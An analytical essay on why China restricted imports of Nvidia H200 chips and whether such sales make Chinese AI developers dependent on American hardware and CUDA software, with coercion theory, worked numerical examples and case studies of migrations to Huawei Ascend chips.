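Chinese officials have never fully explained in public why they let in so few H200s. The nearest thing to an explanation dates from December 2025, when the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in Alibaba and other large companies to ask how many of the chips they needed. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Beijing would treat any purchase as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips, and that purchases must not undermine self-sufficiency. Beijing would have less reason to plan on doing without American chips if it expected them to stay available.

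### The case for buying

The case in China for buying the H200 starts with a shortage of compute. As Wang and Delach describe it in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese media, the argument is that Chinese companies have engineers and customers but too few good chips, so they train models slowly and cannot serve everyone who wants to use them. Even People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran an interview in July 2025 conceding that the Nvidia chip then on offer to China could not meet the training needs of models with a trillion weights.

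A representative of a Chinese cloud company told the business magazine Caixin that Chinese chips had only caught up with the H20. He said his industry had paid a premium even for the H20 and would probably both buy Chinese chips and compete for H200s. Most Chinese models already run on Hopper chips, so an H200 would need little new software.

Prices suggest that China is short of chips suited to training large models. By the end of October 2026 unofficial sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to CNA, about three times the price a year earlier. Xiang Ligang, a prominent telecoms commentator, disputes that there is a shortage. He says that nothing ran short when China stopped buying H20s and that some computing centres stand partly idle. He has a point about the idle centres, since EEFocus' *英伟达恢复向中国出口H20芯片*, a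 trade-press article from July 2025, cites an average utilisation of 30% across China's AI computing centres. But training a large model takes thousands of well-connected chips, so spare capacity scattered over many centres is of little use for it, and developers find it hard to combine Nvidia and Chinese chips in one training cluster.

### The H20 stop of April 2025

Much of the Chinese case against buying rests on what happened to the H20. Chinese companies had bought the chip since early 2024 and planned data centres around it. Then Washington stopped the sales with an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter bars a particular company from selling a product without a licence, and it takes effect without the usual rule-making process, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025 and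 could not ship another $2.5 billion, Asia Times reports. About a third of what it would have delivered that quarter never arrived.

Chips already in China kept working, but companies lost their next delivery and could no longer rely on plans that assumed more of the same chip. They had done nothing in particular to cause this, since the administration objected to the H20 for being too good. Supply resumed only after American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June and traded concessions on niche metals, chip-design software and aircraft parts. In *Beware of the US "chip card"*, a short commentary in the state-run China Daily, Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang (2025) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the controls as a "negotiating chip". So a Chinese company could lose its supply over an unrelated dispute, however carefully it followed the rules.

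The latest stop was the third in about two and a half years. Washington had barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022 and their cut-down successors, the A800 and H800, a year later. Beijing has some reason for optimism, since the latest stop was over in three months and China has things to withhold too. But that is little comfort to a company whose training run depends on chips due next month.

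When Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025, Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the lost trust. A commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* warned that Washington could revoke permission "with a single tweet". Nvidia's terms increased the risk for buyers. In January 2026 it began demanding full payment in advance, a change that Asia Times attributes to uncertainty about Beijing's approval. A company ordering 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each would have had to pay $270 million upfront. In April the nationalist newspaper Global Times called such non-refundable payments unfair when American policy was so unpredictable, according to Trivium China (2026).

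### Domestic makers, security and software

Another objection is that American chips would displace those of China's own chipmakers, which need customers as well as subsidies. Hu Xijin, a well-known media commentator, called the H200 offer a "strategy in plain sight" to keep Chinese companies on American chips and weaken China's motivation to develop its own. The Global Times editorial *美国“放行”H200,映照中国科技自立自强* (2026) likewise accused Washington of using second-best chips to slow China's progress in advanced chipmaking.

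Meng and colleagues also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In Beijing, the argument against buying the chips is almost word for word the one that supporters in Washington make for selling them.

The Chinese chip industry is less hostile to imports than this might suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs* reports that in September 2025 Wei Shaojun, vice president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, urged Asian countries to stop using Nvidia's processors for AI and warned that their current model of development could become "lethal". By January 2026 he welcomed imports that satisfied both governments' rules, though he still suspected that the relaxation of export rules was meant to breed complacency. Wu Zihao, head of Ronghe Semiconductor, thought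 H200s would do Chinese chipmakers little harm in the short term because they supply so little of what cloud companies need. He worried more that dependence on Nvidia's software might become impossible to reverse.

The security objection is that Nvidia's chips may have back doors. When the Cyberspace Administration raised this about the H20 in July 2025, it cited unnamed experts' claims that remote shutdown was a mature technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It did not cite a test of the chip. News organisations then reported that People's Daily had published a commentary asking how it could trust Nvidia. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the commentary had run only on a WeChat account run by the newspaper's commentary desk. That account has more freedom to provoke than the printed newspaper, which conveys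 the leadership's view.

The final concern is lock-in. The People's Daily interview of July 2025 warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to tie customers to its products and said China needed its own software tools. The cloud company representative who spoke to Caixin was unimpressed, saying that China had once imported all its computers and eventually made everything itself.

The last three objections would be much weaker if supply were secure. Depending on a reliable supplier's software mostly affects the price a buyer pays, and a country that can always import chips has less need for its own chipmakers. A remote shutdown function would make a cut-off far more damaging, because Washington could disable the chips China already had as well as block new sales.

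### Dependence as a source of power

In his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, Albert Hirschman, an economist who had left Nazi Germany, distinguished two ways trade makes a country powerful. The "supply effect" is that imports give it goods it needs, including for war. The "influence effect" is that it gains power over its partners because it can interrupt the trade. This influence grows with how much the partner gains from trading, how long and painful its adjustment would be if trade stopped, and how powerful the groups there are whose income depends on the trade. Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which came to buy more than half of Bulgaria's exports while Bulgaria supplied only a small share of Germany's imports.

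The more H200s would speed up Chinese AI, the more China would lose if the supply stopped, so a stronger case for buying also gives Beijing more to fear from a cut-off. Hirschman's point about interest groups also applies, because once Alibaba and ByteDance depend on Nvidia, they have a reason to press Beijing to stay on good terms with Washington.

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that a country expecting many more disputes with the sender of a threat will resist it even if resisting does great immediate harm, because conceding now would weaken its position in the next dispute and suggest that threats work. A country that expects few further disputes concedes more easily. Drezner compares, for example, South Korea, which abandoned a nuclear reprocessing plan in the 1970s under pressure from its American ally, with North Korea, which made concessions in the 1990s only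 in return for inducements. The paradox is that governments are most willing to threaten their adversaries but get the least from them. Drezner mostly studied what happens after a threat is made, but a buyer with the same expectations can also act earlier, by never becoming so dependent that the threat would hurt.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), trace such threats to international networks, which often run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples include SWIFT, the bank messaging service that disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. AI chips have a chokepoint in Nvidia and the American technology behind it, and the tracking functions proposed in Congress would add a panopticon. The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect because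 an excluded bank loses the service at once, while a Chinese data centre keeps the chips it already has.

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger put these ideas into a formal model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). A dominant country, the hegemon, threatens to withhold inputs from foreign firms unless they or their governments do as it asks. The firms choose suppliers for profit and neglect how their combined reliance adds to the hegemon's power over their whole country. Their government therefore has a reason to discourage them from using the hegemon's inputs, even if the country loses some of the gains from trade. In industries where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, each country that withdraws makes the hegemon's product less attractive to the others. So when many governments reduce their reliance separately, trade fragments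 more than is good for them collectively. The model also implies that the hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches control of the entire supply, so a fairly small domestic alternative can remove much of that power.

None of these papers is about H200s, but together they suggest a problem for anyone who hopes to sell chips now and threaten to withhold them later. The strength of the threat depends on how much the buyer relies on those chips, and a buyer that expects the threat will rely on them less.

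### A worked example

A simple illustration shows how this could produce the kind of policy that Beijing reportedly adopted. Suppose the Chinese state approves a use of imported chips only if

$$b > pL + g.$$

Here $b$ is the benefit over using the best Chinese chips available, $p$ is the chance of a cut-off while the country relies on imports, $L$ is the loss if the cut-off comes, and $g$ is the learning that domestic makers forgo. All the numbers are invented. Let $L = 40$, $g = 4$, and $b$ be 20 for training and 10 for inference, where Chinese chips are a closer substitute.

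If the chance of a cut-off, $p$, is 0.1, the bar is $0.1 \times 40 + 4 = 8$, and the state approves both uses. If $p$ is 0.3, the bar rises to 16, and the state approves only training. With these numbers, the state stops approving inference once $p$ reaches 0.15 and stops approving training once $p$ reaches 0.4.

A company that wants the same chips ignores $g$, because most of what Huawei learns from one customer's complaints benefits other customers. It also bears a loss of only 15, since its users, business partners and the state bear the rest. At $p = 0.3$ its bar is $0.3 \times 15 = 4.5$, so it still wants both uses.

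| Chance of a cut-off | State's bar | State approves | Company's bar | Company wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | Training and inference | 1.5 | Training and inference |
| 0.3 | 16 | Training only | 4.5 | Training and inference |
| 0.5 | 24 | Neither | 7.5 | Training and inference |

Chinese technology companies and their government can agree on how likely a cut-off is and still disagree about what to buy. This may be why the companies kept ordering chips that the government did not want them to have.

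Actual companies are somewhat more careful than the one in the example. Heim says that the big Chinese cloud companies all buy Huawei's Ascend chips as a hedge, because they cannot tell when Washington will cut them off. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, so it captures some of the learning that the company in the example ignores. But Lim (2025), in *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*, reports that Chinese technology companies prefer Nvidia partly to avoid relying on competitors like Huawei. The state does not share this worry, because a Chinese company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei then depends on a domestic supplier.

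So far the state either approves a use or refuses it, but Beijing has set quotas. The example produces quotas if the loss from a cut-off grows as the country relies more heavily on imports. Suppose that companies import training chips in equal batches, each of which still brings a benefit of 20. The first batch adds 10 to the loss from a cut-off, the second adds 20, the third 30, and so on. At $p = 0.1$ the state approves 15 batches, at 0.3 it approves five, and at 0.5 it approves three. The state approves fewer batches as its fear of a cut-off grows, even though the chips are as useful as before.

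The training-only approvals reported in July 2026 seem to match the middle row of the table. The example can also explain their timing. Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that the approvals were meant to offset a shortage caused by soaring demand for AI chips. A shortage raises $b$. If the benefit of training on H200s had risen from 15 in January to 20 in July, training would have cleared a bar of 16 only in July, even with no increase in Beijing's trust in Washington.

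This is weak support, because anyone can choose numbers that reproduce a known result. Beijing was also less consistent than the formula. It reportedly approved 400,000 H200s early in 2026, but hardly any of them arrived for months.

### Other explanations for the refusals

Perhaps Beijing just wants to protect its chipmakers and would do so even if supply were secure. If $p$ is zero and $g$ rises to 12 in the example, the bar is 12 and the state again approves training and refuses inference. We therefore cannot tell from the training-only approvals whether Beijing is acting out of protectionism or fear of a cut-off.

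There is good evidence that Beijing is protecting its chipmakers from competition. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* reports that the government offers energy subsidies to data centres that use Chinese chips, even though these consume more power. Liu attributes the refusals before July to protection of domestic chipmakers, and Trivium China called the refusals "a huge mistake" that came at the direct expense of companies building AI models. But a government that feared cut-offs would also protect its chipmakers, because it would need their chips if foreign supply stopped. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, gave this reason in April 2026, when he said independent innovation would give China's AI "the confidence to withstand any containment or suppression". Officials everywhere like to describe protection as security, so his statement is not conclusive evidence of Beijing's motive.

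Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 could provide a better test of Beijing's motives. The card suits inference, where Chinese makers can most easily compete, so a purely protectionist government should keep it out. So far, Nvidia can supply so few that Beijing has hardly had to decide. If officials let large numbers in, protectionism alone would be an unlikely explanation for their policy. Fear of cut-offs would not explain the decision well either, because Washington could stop the 5500 by letter, as it stopped the H20. The most likely reason would be that the chip shortage had become bad enough to outweigh both concerns.

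Beijing may also be refusing chips to win concessions, such as access to the newer Blackwell chips or relief from other controls. Geopolitechs cites an analyst at a Chinese chip-design company who expected approval to depend on relations with Washington and saw refusal as a way to signal toughness. Official statements did vary in tone. In July 2025 the Commerce Ministry complained of American "suppression and containment" when asked about the H20, while in December the Foreign Ministry spoke of "mutually beneficial cooperation" over the H200.

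The refusals fit this explanation less well. Customs began turning H200s away in January 2026, weeks after Washington had made its concession and while relations were fairly good, and Trump's meeting with Xi on 19 November brought no announcement about the chips waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing could be holding out for more in private, but no Chinese official has publicly said what it wants in return for letting the chips in, and a bargainer normally has to state its terms at some point.

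The security explanation involves two fears, American spying and a remote shutdown, and the reported approvals fit the second much better. A government that feared spying would keep H200s away from its best AI laboratories, whose unreleased models are worth stealing, but Beijing has offered the chips to those laboratories, including DeepSeek, for training. A government that feared a shutdown would keep the chips out of services that people use every day. It might still allow them in training, where a stoppage would delay work without cutting off users.

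Even so, fear of a shutdown cannot be the whole explanation. Beijing's rule for state-funded data centres was strict only for projects less than 30% complete, yet a chip that Washington could switch off would be at least as dangerous in a finished building. The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit replacement costs. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar quoted by China Daily, called the security concerns "not baseless" but expected some institutions to buy H200s while others stayed cautious. Such a split is plausible if the concern is real but secondary.

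Future events could separate the explanations better than the record so far:

| Event | Beijing fears cut-offs | Beijing only protects chipmakers | Beijing is bargaining | Beijing fears remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington guarantees supply in a form that is hard to revoke | Imports rise | No change | No change, unless Beijing had asked for this | No change |
| A maker beyond American control offers a comparable chip | Beijing admits it | Beijing restricts it | Beijing admits it and asks Washington for more | Depends on the maker |
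| Inspectors whom Beijing trusts find no remote controls | Small rise | No change | No change | Imports rise |
| Washington gives way on an unrelated matter | No change | No change | Imports rise soon afterwards | No change |

On present evidence, Beijing has acted mainly because it fears being cut off and wants to protect Chinese chipmakers. Fear that the chips could be shut down remotely probably adds to the fear of being cut off. Bargaining may affect the timing of Beijing's actions, though the evidence for this is thin. It is still uncertain how much the fear of cut-offs matters relative to protection, because Washington has never offered China a supply that would be hard to withdraw.

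The American rule on remote access and Nvidia's halt made access even less secure in November 2026. If Beijing mainly fears being cut off, it now has more reason to push companies towards Chinese chips, even during a shortage. It might still admit the H200s already in Hong Kong, because a final delivery is unlikely to create long-term dependence.

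## Whether sales make Chinese developers dependent on American technology

Supporters of H200 sales in Washington and opponents in Beijing both expect Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips to find it hard to switch to other chips. Several Chinese companies had tried by late 2026, and their attempts provide some evidence on whether this is true.

### The argument in its advocates' words

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 15 July 2025 that he wanted to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the layers of hardware and software on which an AI product runs (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He said America would stay one step ahead of what China could build, and that the chip on offer, the H20, was only America's "fourth best".

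David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a more general case at a conference that October. The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Faces Critical AI Decision* quotes him as saying "the way that you win a technology race is to have the biggest ecosystem", with the most developers and apps.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended the idea in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Half the world's AI developers are in China, Huang said, and many of them publish models that anyone can use. If they build on Nvidia's chips, he argued, their models will also run best on those chips in India, Africa and the Middle East. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first, that is a horrible outcome," he said. Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in. Huang replied that drivers can easily change car brands,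 but computing platforms like x86 and Arm, the two main families of processor design, are very hard to replace.

Lutnick mainly wanted Chinese companies to keep buying, while Huang was also thinking about customers in other countries. But both versions rest on the same premises:

1. Chinese companies that buy Nvidia chips write their software for CUDA.
2. Moving that software to Chinese chips is expensive.
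3. It stays expensive for years.
4. The resulting dependence benefits the United States.

The first premise used to be largely true. Developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 on American hardware, according to *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (Hiscott, 2025). But developers can sometimes train a model on Nvidia chips without writing much code that runs only on those chips.

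### What a developer has to rewrite

Most AI developers write their models in a framework, usually PyTorch, which lets them give instructions like "multiply these two matrices" without saying how the chip should do it. For each instruction, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip. Nvidia supplies kernels through CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes as a driver, a runtime and a set of libraries. An adapter called torch_npu connects PyTorch to CANN.

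A model that uses only standard operations can move to Huawei's chips with little effort. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes running a model that understands and generates images on Huawei's Ascend chip. Its developers loaded a Huawei module that redirects CUDA calls to the chip, so they did not have to change any references to CUDA in the model's files. They still had to adapt the heavier calculations to Huawei's kernels and find ways to save memory.

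Custom kernels are the difficult part, and leading developers write many of them. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. At 16 bits per number, each matrix takes about 34 megabytes, far more than fits in the small, fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units. The programmer therefore cuts the matrices into tiles. A tile of 128 by 128 numbers takes 32 kilobytes, and the kernel has to fetch the next tile while the chip works on the current one. The best tile size and timing depend on the chip. An Ascend chip has one unit for matrix arithmetic and another for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and the programmer has to keep both busy. According to *CANN Bench* (2026), whose contact author works at Huawei, each new family of models brings operations that programmers must re-tile and reschedule for Ascend.

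| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | Work needed to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu | Often very little |
| Standard operations | CUDA libraries | CANN libraries | Little, if CANN has the operation |
| Custom kernels | CUDA C | Ascend C | Rewriting and tuning |
| Recording a sequence of operations to replay it faster | CUDA Graphs | ACL Graph | Adjusting it or turning it off |
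| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Retuning and hunting for new faults |

*MindVL* (2025) reports that CANN still lacks some of the rarer operations and that simple adaptations of CUDA-based training frameworks are costly and run slowly. Small projects can often work around the gaps. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes training a model with seven billion weights on eight Ascend chips. The team had to disable PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up a model by generating kernels for it, but the trained model was about as accurate as the original.

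*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a harder move. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips and had to apply twelve patches to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Some of the faults caused crashes at startup. Another corrupted the output without any error message, but only when Yu split the model into two stages on different chips. Yu also switched off several features that would have made the system faster, and under sustained load the chips sometimes failed and the service had to restart. The version that handles images eventually scored at least as well on two standard tests as it had in its original software. This is one person's account of one server, but it suggests that switching chips for inference mostly takes patience and skilled labour.

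### Why training is harder to move

Inference only runs the model forwards. In training, the system also works backwards after each batch of data to calculate how to adjust each weight, so each custom kernel needs a second version for the backward calculation. Training also takes more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per weight, eight times as much as inference at 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes before counting intermediate results.

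Chip faults also matter more in training than in inference. If a chip fails once every 1,000 days on average, a server with 16 chips has a fault about every two months, while a cluster of 10,000 has ten a day. When a chip fails during inference, other servers can take over its requests. In a large training run, the chips have to stay in step, so one failure can stop the whole job until the system reloads a saved copy. A small numerical error that would slightly worsen one answer during inference can also build up over weeks of training.

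This is why Chinese companies moved inference to domestic chips first. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found in July that domestic chips had more than half of the Chinese market, while Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

### How much switching costs

The best published estimates of the extra work come from Chinese engineers who spoke to the South China Morning Post in August 2026, as summarised in VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển*. One, who was moving language models to Ascend, said that training an open model like DeepSeek's took a team of two or three engineers about a month longer than on Nvidia chips. For a new model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, he expected about ten engineers to need more than six extra months. A developer at a Shanghai research institute thought the switch would add at least 50% to his team's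 time and costs. Jiang's *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time* reports that the chairman of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, put the delay from using Chinese chips at three months.

Ten engineers working for six months would cost $1.5 million, assuming $300,000 a year each, compared with $270 million for 10,000 H200s. The delay does more harm, because competitors may overtake a company that releases its model six months late.

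Some of the extra time, though, comes from using a slower or less reliable chip rather than from switching to it. Such a chip would put off even a company starting from scratch, whereas lock-in comes from the one-time effort and expense of switching. Huang told Patel that Chinese developers buy from Nvidia because its chips are better and easier to program. He also said that China has plenty of its own chips and that older manufacturing processes are good enough. When Patel asked how both could be true, Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That is reasonable, but it describes customers who prefer Nvidia rather than ones who can't leave.

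The difference matters once Chinese chips improve. Let $K$ be the one-off cost of switching, $a$ the yearly advantage of the Chinese chips, including their safety from an American cut-off, and $T$ the number of years the company will use them. A company gains from switching if

$$aT > K.$$

Suppose that $K$ is $30 million, mostly from delay, and $T$ is four years. The Chinese chips then have to be worth at least $7.5 million a year more to the company. That is less than 3% of the purchase price per year for a company replacing $270 million of Nvidia chips, but more than half for a company with 500 chips, which would cost $13.5 million.

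So the largest buyers should be the least locked in, because they spread the cost of switching over the most chips. American companies fit this pattern. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* points out that Google now trains its Gemini models on its own chips and that Anthropic has moved most of its computing away from Nvidia, although neither was under political pressure to switch. Small companies can follow once a large one has published the code, which is probably why the Beijing engineer's estimate for DeepSeek's open models was so low.

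### Chinese migrations in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek has tried hardest to switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips. It trained R1 on about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. The authorities then reportedly persuaded it to train the successor on Huawei's Ascend 910 series. DeepSeek ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's CANN software, so it returned to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* says that some of the Nvidia chips it used instead were allegedly smuggled. That article relays a Wall Street Journal report that probably describes the same attempt. The problem seems to have been scale, because by September 2025 DeepSeek was already training some of its smaller models on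 Huawei chips, according to a report in The Information cited by Taipei Times (2025).

The next attempts went better. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei said it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on Ascend chips. Post-training teaches an existing model to follow instructions and takes much less computing than pre-training, the first and longest stage. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used a cluster of 1,000 chips, a figure from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training more generally. In mid-June Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, found no leading Chinese model known to have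 been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, may be an exception. According to VTC News, Meituan says it trained the model, which also has 1.6 trillion weights, entirely on 50,000 Chinese chips. It has not named the chips' maker. If the claim is true, developers can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, though we don't know how much longer the training took or what it cost.

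Moonshot took the opposite course with Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer. It reportedly trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China, and linked servers across several data centres to get enough of them. It also used Nvidia's H20 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers have since adapted K3 to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* that ByteDance is designing its own AI chip and that the American company Qualcomm is helping it secure manufacturing capacity. This suggests that ByteDance wants to move away from Nvidia, since it would be unlikely to pay for a new chip and new software if it expected to stay. It doesn't show that the move has succeeded.

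On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries, along with Ascend support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan and Dylan Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Huawei's newer Ascend 950. By DeepSeek's own figures, users typically waited 0.28 seconds for the first word fragment and then received about 138 a second. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes that most of the input was already cached, which speeds up responses.

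Pre-training is the remaining test of whether Chinese developers depend on American technology. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese press report in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An earlier plan of this kind failed, so the outcome of V5's training will be better evidence about lock-in than forecasts.

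The third premise, that switching stays expensive, therefore looks weak for inference and uncertain for training. It might still hold because new model designs keep requiring new kernels, and *CANN Bench* argues that there are already too many for people to write by hand. But AI may take over much of this work. *TrainBridge* (2026) studies AI agents that convert training programs from Nvidia chips to Huawei's class of chip. For one small language model, the converted program has to match the original's accuracy at the same point in training. If agents become reliable at such conversions, they will lower $K$ for everyone, including anyone who wants to move back to Nvidia.

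### A sold chip keeps working

Even a developer who cannot easily leave CUDA may not be dependent on the United States. Just Security compares AI chips to generators. A power company can cut off a customer's electricity, but a manufacturer cannot control a generator once the customer owns it. An H200 in a Chinese data centre will likewise keep running whatever its owner wants even if Washington stops further sales.

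The Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025, on Nvidia's H800. Washington had barred sales of that chip to China two years earlier, but according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025), Moonshot used chips stockpiled before the ban.

The comparison understates how much a cut-off would harm a growing company. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and plans to double its computing power every year. If Washington stopped sales, the company would have half the computing power it planned after one year and a quarter after two. That harm is considerable, but it builds slowly enough to give the company time to look for another supplier.

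A seller would have more power if its chips needed continued software support. A customer cut off from Nvidia's CUDA updates would have to do more of the improvements and fixes itself, but the installed version would keep running. Nvidia also supports its chips for years. It did not drop Volta, a generation from 2017, from new versions of CUDA until August 2025, and on the same schedule it would support Hopper chips until about 2030. A supplier could design chips that stop working unless it renews a permission, but Beijing cites the fear of such functions as one reason for distrusting Nvidia.

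A developer that rents compute rather than buying chips depends on its provider as a customer depends on a power company. The developer never owns the chips and loses access to all of them when the provider closes its account.

| Arrangement | The day after a cut-off | One year later | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | All 10,000 chips work | 10,000 chips instead of 20,000 | Find other chips for growth |
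| Sale with continued software support | All 10,000 chips work | 10,000 chips with ageing software | Find other chips and maintain the software |
| Rented compute | No chips | Whatever it has rented or bought elsewhere | Move all its work at once |

Both Just Security and Hiscott therefore prefer renting to selling. Renting gives the provider a steady income, and Hiscott adds that the provider can check who its customers are and what they are doing. Their reasoning about influence seems right, but a company that worries about being cut off has the most reason to avoid renting, at least for work that must not be interrupted. Washington itself restricted remote access for Chinese companies in November 2026.

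### From chips to models and cloud services

Some advocates expect chip sales to help American companies sell models and other services. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has equated winning the AI race with market share, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes to export hardware, models and applications together. Hiscott doubts that selling chips leads to selling models, since a company can use American chips to train and run Chinese models.

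She is probably right about China, where nearly all the models of 2024 were Chinese and trained on American hardware. Worldwide, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most popular family of open models, and many of its users were Western companies with American chips. According to Fortune (2026), even large American companies were using Chinese models to save money by July 2026. Selling chips to a Chinese cloud company also doesn't give American cloud companies a share of its business. American cloud companies can operate in mainland China only through local partners, and the chips help their Chinese competitors.

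Hiscott thinks American officials have drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei's success in exporting 5G mobile networks. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software with it, but an AI chip can run anybody's model.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Huang's argument, because he grants that the open models are Chinese. He expects them to create demand for whichever chips they run on best. Nvidia publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, on a similar bet that they will increase sales of its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). If Chinese developers optimised their models for Huawei's chips, customers elsewhere might have a reason to buy them.

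Patel replied that Nvidia's engineers could adapt a popular open model to Nvidia's chips, and that a model tuned for Huawei's chips, which are made with an older process, would still have to run better on them than on Nvidia's newest chips. DeepSeek's serving code supports his first point, since it runs on both Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell. Huawei was also short of chips to export in 2025, when Hiscott estimated that it would make about 805,000, too few for China alone. But TechNode reports that Huawei's cloud business began offering Ascend 950 computing abroad in December 2026, which makes Huang's concern more likely to come true. The United States benefits from keeping open models compatible with Nvidia's chips, but this may not require selling many chips to China.

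### What happened with Windows

In 1998 Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, expressed a hope similar to Lutnick's. He told students that Chinese users did not pay for software, but that if they were going to steal it, he wanted them to steal Microsoft's. He said they would get "sort of addicted", and Microsoft would work out how to collect the money later.

The prediction that Chinese users would become dependent on Microsoft's software largely came true. Windows became the standard on Chinese computers, mostly in pirated copies, and the software people needed at work ran on it. Chinese authorities backed alternatives such as Red Flag Linux, whose maker closed in 2014. That year the central government's procurement agency excluded Windows 8 from its purchases, shortly after Microsoft stopped supporting the widely used Windows XP. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had ordered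 government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. Yet in the mid-2020s most Chinese desktop computers still ran Windows. Dependence on foreign software can evidently last for many years despite official opposition, at least outside government offices.

The benefits to the United States were much smaller. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that China provided about 1.5% of the company's revenue. There is no well-known case of Washington using Windows to obtain a concession from Beijing. When Washington restricted American sales to Huawei in 2019, Microsoft needed a licence to supply it with Windows. In 2025 Huawei released computers that ran its own operating system.

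AI chips differ from Windows in ways that mostly make lock-in harder. Anyone could copy Windows for free, so neither government could ration it, and most users had it before Beijing began to resist. Its users were also ordinary people who relied on thousands of programs, many of which had no Linux version. CUDA's heaviest Chinese users are a few dozen organisations with excellent engineers, and PyTorch hides many of the differences between chips. But nobody can pirate a chip, so dependence on Nvidia's hardware would bring in more money than dependence on Windows did.

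### How many chips lock-in would take

Nvidia once had almost the whole Chinese market, so its sales there left developers with habits and code that favour CUDA. To keep this advantage, it would have to supply enough chips for developers to plan their next models around them.

DeepSeek's R1 and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each involved about 50,000 chips. If ten leading Chinese developers each needed a cluster of this size and replaced a quarter of their chips every year, they would have to import 125,000 chips a year to keep 500,000 in use. Expanding their clusters by half in the first year would raise that year's imports to 375,000. Under Beijing's restrictions, perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 H200s had reached the mainland by November 2026. The companies that received about 10,000 each got a fifth of one such cluster.

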